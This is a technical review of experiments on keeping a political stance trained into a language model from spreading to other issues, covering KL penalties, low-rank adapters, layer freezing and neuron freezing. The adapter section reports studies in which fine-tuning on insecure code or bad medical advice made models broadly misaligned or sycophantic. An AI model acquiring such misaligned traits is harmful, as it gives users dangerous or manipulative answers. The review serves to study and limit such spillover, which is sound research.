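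The penalty probably had little influence on these results. When 90% of users prefer one answer, the implied reward gap is about 2.2. Dividing that by a β of 0.1 gives about 22, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty. The amount of training more likely limited the change. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Törnberg and colleagues increased the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 without changing the mix of preferences. This left the optimum unchanged, but disagreement between the copies rose from 21% to 33%, so the shorter runs must have stopped well short of the optimum.

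After a lighter version of the main training, with a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. That may be little more than noise, since two copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned from the same mixed population also disagreed on 3.8%. The experiment doesn't vary β or include supervised runs for comparison, so it can't show whether the lighter training confined the stance or just failed to teach it.

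A small Stanford study, *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, tested whether a model trained on one country's preferences about everyday conversations would agree more with public opinion in that country. It used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 preference pairs from raters in a different country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico). The conversations had no overt political content.

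None of the four copies reliably did. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, all four scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, for example in their use of colons and question marks, but a classifier distinguished their answers with only 53% accuracy.

The study describes itself as preliminary and suggests that the model may have been too small. Törnberg and colleagues shifted the same model substantially with explicitly political pairs, so size can't be the whole explanation, but they also used far more pairs. The null result is mild evidence that models don't easily pick up raters' politics from neutral preferences. It doesn't show that DPO would keep a stance it had been used to teach from spreading.

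### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Better evidence about staying close to the reference model comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. Across dozens of runs with different settings, reinforcement learning preserved scores on unrelated benchmarks much better at the same level of success on the new task. Tests of political regularizers likewise need to compare methods at the same amount of opinion shift.

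Among the measurements Shenfeld and colleagues tried, KL(reference, model) on the new task best predicted the forgetting, and it requires no data from the old tasks. In a toy problem with images of digits and clothing, it predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, regardless of the training method. In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors in the toy problem, with an R² of at most 0.58, even after scaling each weight by its estimated importance for the old task.

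Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the reference model because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives. Suppose the reference model gives a right-leaning answer about taxes 10% of the time: 6% in a practical tone, 3% in a cautious one and 1% in a dry academic one. If all three earn the same reward and left-leaning answers earn none, the fully rewarded model closest to the reference gives the three in the same proportions, at 60%, 30% and 10%. Supervised fine-tuning on academic answers would make nearly every answer academic. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some simplifying conditions, a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to this closest solution, with distance measured by KL(model, reference).

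In the toy problem, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. The data therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

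In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in larger models. The table gives the change in percentage points on the trained task, followed by the average loss on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
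| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These reinforcement runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference, except when training Llama models to follow instructions. Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the benefit to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes during training. They got most of that benefit in supervised training by having the model write new answers before each pass through the data and keeping the correct ones.

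Training a model only on its own correct answers caused severe forgetting. This is awkward for the explanation based on KL divergence, because such training should yield exactly the correct solution closest to the original model. Perhaps repeated training on a limited sample of answers pushes a model far beyond the distribution they came from. The measured divergences also fit the theory less well than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across all runs. One small Qwen model had a divergence of 35 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic but lost less than one point on other tasks. After supervised training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, its divergence was only 3, but it lost 14 points.

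Both papers find that on-policy training reduces forgetting, but they differ on whether distance from the reference model explains why. For someone training a model to take a political stance, a small KL divergence on taxation questions would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the model on policing.

### From forgotten skills to changed opinions

Nearly all of these benchmarks measure skills. A chemistry question has the same correct answer whatever a model's political leaning, so a model's benchmark scores could stay the same while the views it expresses on policing change a lot. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests, which measure something closer to a disposition, but the table averages their scores with the skill scores.

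Forgetting and spillover may also have different causes. A model that forgets arithmetic has lost an ability, whereas a model that becomes right-leaning on policing has extended what it learned about taxation. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning transferred better to related tasks than supervised fine-tuning did. Such transfer is useful in mathematics, but in politics it could mean more spillover.

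The advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on having several ways to succeed. On a forced-choice question with one rewarded option, the only perfect solution is to pick that option every time, so every training method that reaches it ends at the same distance from the reference model. Free text allows more than one successful answer, so on-policy training might preserve the model's usual voice, as a KL penalty might, but nothing about it would specifically discourage a general change in the model's politics.

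How much a model forgets during reinforcement learning may also depend on whether its old knowledge is separate from the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a simulation that represented a model's behavior as a curve with one or two peaks. When old knowledge and the new task had separate peaks, the equivalent of reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other nearly intact. With a single peak, it caused slightly more forgetting than the equivalent of supervised training. If a model's opinions on taxation and policing both depend mainly on one general leaning, they may resemble the single-peak case.

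Some stances may also be too rare to reinforce. The reinforcement runs in *Retaining by Doing* sampled five answers per prompt. A stance that appears in 10% of the model's answers will appear in at least one of the five for 41% of prompts. At 0.1%, it will appear for only one prompt in 200, and the other prompts will provide no reward to learn from. In the simulation, the model also began to lose old behavior under reinforcement learning when the target was far from the model's starting point.

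DPO can train on written answers that express a stance the model never produces, but its calculations become unreliable in that case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implied reward is poorly calibrated when the reference probability is small, and undefined when it is zero. Törnberg and colleagues' method had the same limitation as reinforcement learning, because they sampled the candidate answers from the model. If all eight samples for a question chose the same option, that question produced no training pairs.

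A developer could avoid this problem with a reward that rises gradually as answers move from left to right, so that even a slightly less left-leaning answer earns some reward. Another option is a short round of supervised fine-tuning to make the new stance common enough to reinforce. But that round would have nothing built in to keep the model close to the reference model, and it could cause spillover before reinforcement learning begins.

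## Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts changes to a model's weights, whereas a KL penalty restricts changes to its answers. Training with LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adjusts only a small addition to them. Most developers choose LoRA because it needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. One might also expect a smaller change to the weights to have fewer side effects, so that training a model to take a stance on taxation would affect its stance on policing less.

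### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. Take a matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + sBA,

where W₀ stays frozen, s is a fixed scaling factor, and training adjusts only A and B. These two matrices are thin: A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the reference model when training begins.

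At rank 8, each of the two thin matrices holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 trainable numbers, for a total of 65,536. That is 0.39% of the 16,777,216 numbers in the full matrix.

In a rank-8 adapter, A reduces the 4,096 incoming activations to eight numbers, and B uses those numbers to weight eight fixed patterns, whose sum is added to the output. The adapter can therefore change the output in at most eight independent directions, but its rank doesn't limit how large the changes are or which prompts they affect.

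### One direction, every prompt

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For incoming activations x, the adapter adds

s(a · x)b.

The direction b is always the same, and a · x sets how strongly it applies. If a · x is close to zero except in text about taxation, the adapter's effect is narrow. If a · x is instead about the same for all text, an adapter with the same number of parameters pushes every answer the same way.

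Real adapters can come close to the second case, even at a higher rank. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. One task was to always choose the riskier of two options. After this training, a model may describe itself as a risk-taker, though no training example says so. They recorded what each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line, although the adapter could have used 64 directions. On most tasks, training a single added vector instead of an adapter generalized at least as well.

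Wang and colleagues picked tasks already known for surprising generalization, so their adapters may be unusually simple. They also compared the additions without regard to sign or size, which could have differed between the two texts.

If an adapter in the two-parameter model can move only the general leaning g, the loss is ½(1 − g)² and training ends at g = 1. The intended shift and the spillover are then both 1, so the spillover is twice the 0.5 that results from training both parameters. An adapter that could move only the issue-specific adjustment t would eliminate the spillover, but a low rank does not make an adapter more likely to move t than g.

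### Learning less or forgetting less

LoRA's reputation for mild side effects comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and measured forgetting with tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the best adapter solved 22.4%. On the tests of forgetting, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and that adapter scored 61.7%.

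Those figures alone could just mean that the adapter had trained more weakly, so Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning for training runs of different lengths. LoRA had the better trade-off for programming. After training on written programming exercises and solutions, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and forgot less. For mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off, and the rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning did.

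Raising the rank generally increased both learning and forgetting, so the rank mostly controlled how strongly LoRA trained the model. Rank 256 is also not small, since on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it trains 12.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods at equal accuracy on six text-classification tasks, using the small language model RoBERTa. LoRA caused less forgetting on all six. But with some learning rates and scaling factors, it caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning despite nearly identical accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier abilities with plain LoRA.

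Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the adapted weight matrix that resemble none in the original. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the strongest directions. Shrinking the intruder dimensions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and barely reduced its performance on the new task. If a general political leaning took the form of an intruder dimension, shrinking it might reduce spillover, but these experiments measured skills, not opinions.

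### When a lower rank spreads more

A low rank made one harmful trait spread more. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both methods started from the same weights, used the same prompt format, and made one pass through the data. A judge model graded answers to eight general questions unrelated to programming.

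With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. When training started from the version of Qwen that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. The difference persisted in four repetitions with different random seeds. Across a range of learning rates and training lengths, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on secure code caused much less misalignment, so the vulnerabilities in the insecure code caused most of the effect.

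Drake and Eberstadt then varied the rank, with one run at each.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment fell with each increase in rank, while the rate of insecure code, the trained behavior, rose unevenly. A full fine-tuning run ended with about 11% insecure code, though that figure may not be directly comparable. Weaker training therefore can't explain the low misalignment at high ranks. At low ranks, the model learned less of the trained behavior and misbehaved more elsewhere, so by the equal-shift standard a low rank spread the trait more instead of confining it.

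The rank-64 result is less reliable than it looks in the table. Models trained at higher ranks often answered general questions with code, and at rank 64 only about 12% of answers were prose. The 3.1% in the last row therefore represents about three answers. There is a better check for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt prompted a fully fine-tuned coding version of Qwen to reason in words first. About 90% of its answers were then prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

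### A shortcut through the general trait

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern with a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Adding this direction to a model that had not learned from insecure code made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

They then measured how far each training method moved the activations along this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank-1 adapter moved them by +0.17, rank 32 by +0.11 and rank 64 by +0.05, while full fine-tuning moved them by −0.10. The small negative value also appeared after full fine-tuning on secure code, so it isn't specific to harmful data, but it suggests that full fine-tuning differs from LoRA with a very high rank.

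In their account, writing insecure code well requires many specific adjustments, and a low-rank adapter has little capacity for them. Becoming a generally malicious assistant requires only one direction and makes insecure code somewhat more probable, so the adapter learns that instead. In the two-parameter model, this means slowing t more than g. If g moves at speed 1 and t at speed 0.25, spillover is 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the intended shift instead of 0.5.

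Two measurements support the account. In the original model, pushing activations in the misaligned direction reduced the training loss on insecure code, while pushing them in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the misaligned direction hardly affected the loss, as expected if the model had learned the task in some other way. Checkpoints from full fine-tuning never showed more than 0.75% misalignment, so the model didn't learn the shortcut first and lose it later. However, the misaligned direction also reduced the loss on secure code, about 70% as much, so most of the supposed shortcut may have little to do with malice.

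If the account is right, blocking the shortcut should help. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter with the misaligned direction removed from the activations throughout, then tested the model without removing it. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction during training instead. Insecure code fell only from 10.4% to 8.0%. On the probit scale, the drop in misalignment was nearly three times as large as the drop in insecure code. This result looks like confinement, though it comes from a single run.

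They also tried inoculation, adding a prompt during training that presents the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, but the share of coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%, so some of the benefit may have come from weaker learning.

In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from misalignment. When they tested it without the push, about 50% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 24% after ordinary training. The result was similar in all three repetitions, and pushing in random directions caused no increase. The model apparently compensated for the push by learning a stronger tendency toward misalignment, which remained when the push stopped.

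Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction helps with insecure code and can hurt with overtly harmful advice. But the interventions also differed, since one deleted the direction and the other subtracted a fixed amount of it. Someone trying to keep a general left-right direction out of tax training could get either result.

### Where the pattern stops

The effect of rank did not appear in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment from insecure code stayed at about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Google's Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from another family, learned to write about twice as much insecure code, but its general misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance.

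Full fine-tuning is not safe in general either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. The figure was 14% for risky financial advice and 6% for dangerous advice about extreme sports, even though the sports advice was rated separately as the most explicitly harmful of the three kinds of bad advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

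To explain these cases, Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on how close the training task is to general misalignment inside the model. Bad medical advice would be close enough to cause general misalignment under any training method, while insecure code would be far enough away to cause it only when the adapter has too little capacity. This fits their results, but their direct measure of closeness barely distinguished the two datasets. They also never trained an adapter on the medical advice, which would have been the obvious test. The comparisons of datasets and of ranks rest on single runs, and all the results except the Gemma test come from one model family.

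### Unsafe medical advice at eight ranks

Mukherjee and colleagues trained adapters on bad medical advice and found that rank made little difference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA at eight ranks from 1 to 256, and also with full fine-tuning. For each, they fitted a separate probit line relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe advice in another domain. Across five other domains, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13.

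This gap is small but not negligible. When 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, their probit score is 1, so lowering the slope by 0.13 lowers the other domain's score by 0.13 if the intercept stays the same. Near the middle of the scale, that is a drop of about 5 percentage points. The intercept might also differ between methods, but the published comparison covers only the slopes.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in three ways, any of which could explain the disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model, and Drake and Eberstadt also found no effect of rank at that size. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained on medical advice, and the closeness account predicts that the effects of this training should spread at any rank. Finally, they tested for unsafe advice on subjects such as cooking and home repair,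 which are much closer to the training data than the general questions used to test models trained on insecure code.

Two experiments on Qwen2.5-32B would help show whether the disagreement comes from the type of data or the size of the model. The first would train adapters on bad medical advice at several ranks. If they gave the same line at every rank, the type of data would be the likely reason. If a low rank made medical advice spread further too, the size of the model would matter more. The second would train adapters on insecure code, with several learning rates at each rank.

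### Adapters in the opinion experiments

Several political experiments described earlier used LoRA, and the models' opinions on other issues changed anyway. For the sports-team experiment, Terry trained rank-32 adapters on the same 32-billion-parameter model that Drake and Eberstadt used. Terry's learning rate was 20 times theirs, which might help explain the gibberish in some answers. The Democratic and Republican models that Törnberg and colleagues trained with adapters also diverged on subjects left out of training.

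Graham and colleagues used rank-64 adapters for their Gemma-3 replication. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics answers moved the model left on all ten other subjects, including shifts of 0.13 on criminal justice, health and science. The right-leaning answers had a narrower effect, with shifts of −0.11 on criminal justice and −0.12 on education but no more than 0.05 on any other subject.

They also repeated the training at rank 32, and at rank 64 with half as many passes through the data. The table gives the ideological spillover, calculated from their results as half the difference between the left-trained and right-trained models.

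| Rank | Passes through the data | Spillover, judged answers | Spillover, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 0.040 | 0.085 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.054 | 0.091 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.124 |

Halving the rank reduced spillover by about a third, the opposite of what happened with insecure code. But halving the training reduced it too, by 14% on judged answers and 27% on forced-choice questions, so the model may have learned less at the lower rank. Graham and colleagues don't report the shift on economics for these runs, so it's impossible to tell whether the smaller adapter confined the stance to economics or weakened it.

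None of these experiments compared an adapter with full fine-tuning of the same model. The GPT-4.1 results can't provide this comparison either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose which weights its fine-tuning service changes.

If closeness matters in politics as Drake and Eberstadt suggest, taxation is probably more like bad medical advice than insecure code. A right-leaning answer about taxes already expresses a political attitude in plain words, so a general rightward lean should fit the training data well at any rank. A higher rank would then give the model more capacity to learn an opinion about taxes alone, but training would do little to favor that narrower opinion.

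## Freezing layers and neurons

A low-rank adapter usually covers every layer of a model, so it limits the form of a change but not its location. Freezing limits the location instead, by holding some weights at their original values and letting the rest change without restriction. If a general political leaning depends on different weights from an opinion about taxation, freezing the weights behind the leaning would make it hard to change while leaving the opinion free to change. In the two-parameter model, that means slowing g but not t.

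It is hard to know which weights to freeze. Researchers have tried choosing them by depth, where they train only a few layers at a time, and by function, where they freeze individual neurons that seem to affect a model's politics in general.

### Early and late layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the activations from the layer below and passes them on, and the final activations determine the probability of every possible next token. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, and four other models on unsafe advice, changing only three consecutive layers in each run and freezing everything else.

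Training late layers spread the trait less than training early ones. When the models learned unsafe medical advice, the slope of the probit line for home-repair advice was 0.63 after training the first three layers and 0.37 after training the last three. For example, if both methods gave unsafe home-repair advice 30% of the time when half of the medical answers were unsafe, raising the medical rate to 90% would raise the home-repair rate to 61% after training the first layers and 48% after training the last.

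The late layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 cases when Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model. The slope also fell fairly steadily as they moved the trainable layers deeper into a model. The pattern held when they changed the judge model and its instructions.

But training late layers can look good in this comparison just because training early layers does badly. In OLMo-3, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 1.15 from medical advice to extreme sports, compared with 0.82 for ordinary training of all layers and 0.69 for training only the last three. Most of the gap between early and late layers therefore came from the early layers, which spread the trait more than ordinary training did.

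In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than ordinary training of all layers for every pair of domains. The median difference was 0.28, more than twice the largest effect of adapter rank or weight decay in the same model. Of the constraints that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, this one has the strongest evidence of confining a trait.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The 28-percentage-point reduction mentioned earlier, for models that had clearly learned the trait, came from comparing late layers with early ones at equal trained-domain rates. The late layers did better in 94% of those comparisons, but there is no matched comparison with ordinary training.

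### A possible cost of training late layers

Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters. They tested whether the layers that spread the trait most are those where the model represents it most strongly, by adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of one layer at a time without changing any weights. The middle layers produced by far the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where an intervention most easily produces a trait is therefore a poor guide to which layers to freeze.

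Late layers may generalize less, whatever they learn. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slopes again fell with depth, although this time the trained behavior was a useful skill and answers were scored against a reference instead of by a judge model.

That could be a drawback for a political stance. A developer who trains a model to favor lower taxes presumably wants it to keep that stance in other languages and with unfamiliar wording. If late layers generalize less in every respect, the stance might not appear in some of those cases. A good test would therefore measure both the spillover onto other issues and the intended shift on tax questions quite different from the training data.

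### Does a political leaning behave like sycophancy?

Sycophancy spread almost completely regardless of the depth of the layers that changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that every domain behaves like part of the training domain.

The format of the data may have contributed to this. In the published examples, a user gives a name and states a false belief, and the answer agrees enthusiastically. One such belief is that someone with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. A legal example has the same form. A model can fit such data by learning to agree with whatever the user believes, regardless of the subject.

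A political leaning spreads about as far as sycophancy does, at least in GPT-4.1, where the spillover from economics was nearly as large as the intended shift. Graham and colleagues found a similar effect with answers about workplace HR policy and practical finance, so it doesn't depend on openly ideological material. If political leanings spread this easily in general, training only late layers may achieve very little.

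Other results look more like those for unsafe advice, where the domain matters. Fine-tuning on economics answers changed GPT-4.1's opinions on criminal justice more than its opinions on food, and fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers had a narrow effect on Gemma-3. Questions about taxes and policing also share no format unless the researchers give them one.

No one has published a test of how the choice of layers to train affects a model's political stances, though it would be easy to run. A researcher could train Gemma-3 on the 200 right-leaning economics answers several times, updating all the layers in some runs and only the last three in others, and compare spillover between runs that shifted its economic opinions equally. The researcher should repeat this with the left-leaning answers, because Gemma-3's opinions spread further in that direction.

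### Finding political neurons

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of any constraint on political stances, freezing neurons instead of layers. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward network. It computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming activations and adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to that number. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

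The researchers suspected that some neurons affect a model's stance on every political topic while others affect only one. To find them, they used the six topics of IdeoINST, the dataset of partisan questions and answers introduced earlier, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a model separately on each topic, once with left-leaning answers and once with right-leaning ones. This gave 12 models.
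2. For each topic, they ran the left-trained and right-trained models on the same text and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer.
3. They gave each neuron a score for the topic: the square root of the average of (a_right − a_left)², where a_right and a_left are its activations in the two models.
4. They made a list of the highest-scoring neurons for each topic, using a threshold of 5%.
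5. They classed the neurons on all six lists as general political neurons. The remaining neurons on a topic's list became its topic-specific neurons.

General political neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons (roughly 20,000 in Llama-3.1-8B), and topic-specific ones about 0.65% (roughly 3,000). The two percentages add up to 5%, so they seem to describe the list for a single topic. If so, about 87% of the neurons on each list were on all six lists. Six random lists of this length would have had practically no neurons common to all of them.

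Such a large overlap is consistent with a general political leaning, but it doesn't establish that these neurons are political. The score uses raw activations, so neurons whose activations are usually large or vary a lot will tend to differ more between any two fine-tuned models. Comparing a model trained on formal prose with one trained on casual prose might pick out many of the same neurons. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

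The topic-specific category is also looser than its name implies. A neuron on five of the six lists isn't general by the definition, so it counts as topic-specific for five topics.

### Moving activations between models

The researchers next used activation patching to test whether the neurons influence a model's stance. They asked a right-trained model a question and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then asked the original model the same question and replaced those neurons' activations with the recorded ones while it wrote its answer, without changing its weights.

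Patching the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right on all six topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic substantially moved the model's stance on that topic and only slightly moved its stance on the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small shifts to overlap between the topics in the dataset. They report similar results for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The general neurons also shifted answers on the Political Compass Test and the IDRlabs Ideologies Test, two questionnaires they had not used to find these neurons.

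The result for topic-specific neurons is the more convincing of the two. There are nearly seven times as many general neurons, and they differ most consistently between left-trained and right-trained models, so copying their activations could be expected to carry over much of the new stance. It is harder to explain why a few thousand neurons would affect mostly one topic unless the model stores part of its opinion on that topic separately. If it does, real models contain something like the parameter t, and a constraint could use that separation to confine a stance to its topic.

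### Training with the general neurons frozen

InhibitFT builds on these findings. During fine-tuning, the program calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss, then sets the change to zero for the output weights and biases of the general neurons. All other weights, including those of the topic-specific neurons, train normally.

Zhang and colleagues measured spillover as the typical size of the stance change on the five topics left out of training:

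R = √[ (1/5) Σ (S_i − S_i,ref)² ].

Here S_i is the fine-tuned model's score on topic i, S_i,ref is the reference model's score, and the sum runs over the five topics. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and the scores run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), as in the original experiments with IdeoINST. The table gives R for Llama-3.1-8B after training on right-leaning answers.

| Trained topic | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
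|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

Freezing the general neurons can reduce spillover substantially. Before training, the model's average score on the five topics other than crime was about −0.55. If training on crime moved each of them right by 0.847, their average would have risen to about +0.3. With the general neurons frozen, a shift of 0.433 would have brought it to about −0.1, still slightly left of center. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce spillover for any of the six topics.

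Zhang and colleagues report a 20.6% improvement for this model. The average reduction in R is 0.207 points on the stance scale, so the percentage seems to be that absolute difference multiplied by 100. The average reduction is about a third of the original spillover. The same calculation gives 35% for Qwen2.5-3B, 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and 40% for Llama-3.2-3B. The reported figure for Llama-3.2-3B, 20.3%, doesn't match its published scores either way, since the average absolute reduction was 0.152.

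Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover for all six topics in all four models, so the overall effect is probably not due to chance. Individual results are less reliable. Freezing random neurons should have done nothing, but it raised R by 0.2 after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on race, a change as large as the average benefit of freezing the general neurons. The reduction of 0.042 for science could therefore easily be noise.

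R also can't be negative, so random errors inflate it. If each topic has 100 test questions, as in the patching experiments, R could be around 0.1 even if no opinion had changed. The judge had no neutral label, so answers without a clear leaning probably added to the noise.

### The shift on the trained topic

Less spillover counts as confinement only if the model still shifts as intended on the trained topic. Zhang and colleagues say that it did, but the 2025 version of their work shows the scores on that topic mainly in charts. Its tables cover spillover, grammar and the relevance of the answers. A model could score well on grammar and relevance without having learned the new stance.

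Even identical scores on the trained topic might not mean that the models were trained equally strongly. Six passes through the training data may have brought many of them close to the right-hand end of the scale, where differences in training strength can fail to show up in the scores.

Freezing random neurons isn't a strong enough control for this. The general neurons are, by definition, among those that differ most between left-trained and right-trained models, so freezing them probably slows training more than freezing the same number of random neurons. Checkpoints from early in ordinary training would be a fairer comparison.

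All the tests of InhibitFT used models trained toward the right. The reference models leaned left on almost every topic, so they had plenty of room to move in that direction. R counts any change as spillover, whether ideological or a side effect of fine-tuning in general, and separating the two requires training in both directions. Zhang and colleagues trained left-leaning models to find the neurons, but didn't report how well freezing works for those models.

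They also compared InhibitFT only with ordinary training and random freezing. A KL penalty on other issues, elastic weight consolidation or simply training fewer layers might have achieved the same reduction with less effort. Finding the neurons took 12 fine-tuning runs for each model, and those runs included all five topics used to measure spillover. The method may work less well on an issue that wasn't used to choose the neurons, such as foreign policy. A developer could check this by finding the neurons on four topics and measuring spillover on the other two.

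In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still report a 20% reduction and conclude that freezing about 5% of neurons is enough. They now write in the abstract that training on one topic affects a model's stance on "broad topics" rather than "unrelated" ones, a sensible correction for topics like crime and race, which are clearly related. In the abstract, they also now place the political neurons in the middle and later layers rather than mostly in the topmost layers.

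### When freezing more neurons makes things worse

Freezing more neurons might reduce spillover further. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the topic lists, which determines how many neurons count as general. The table shows R for Llama-3.1-8B on three trained topics.

| Threshold for each topic's list | Crime | Economy | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 0.847 | 0.682 | 0.517 |
| 2.5% | 0.608 | 0.524 | 0.483 |
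| 5% | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.278 |
| 7.5% | 0.423 | 0.425 | 0.282 |
| 10% | 0.450 | 0.516 | 0.303 |
| 15% | 0.583 | 0.523 | 0.441 |
| 25% | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.486 |

Spillover was lowest with lists of 5% or 7.5% and rose with longer lists. With lists of 25%, most of the benefit had disappeared. Zhang and colleagues explain that longer lists no longer separate general neurons from topic-specific ones.

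But the neurons frozen at 5% were still frozen at 25%, because the longer list includes the shorter one. The returning spillover must have come from changes elsewhere in the model. In the two-parameter model, slowing g relative to t reduces spillover, but the benefit disappears if t then slows by the same amount. Freezing topic-specific neurons along with the general ones could have the same effect, because training then has to reach the new stance through the remaining weights, which may be no better at confining it to the topic.

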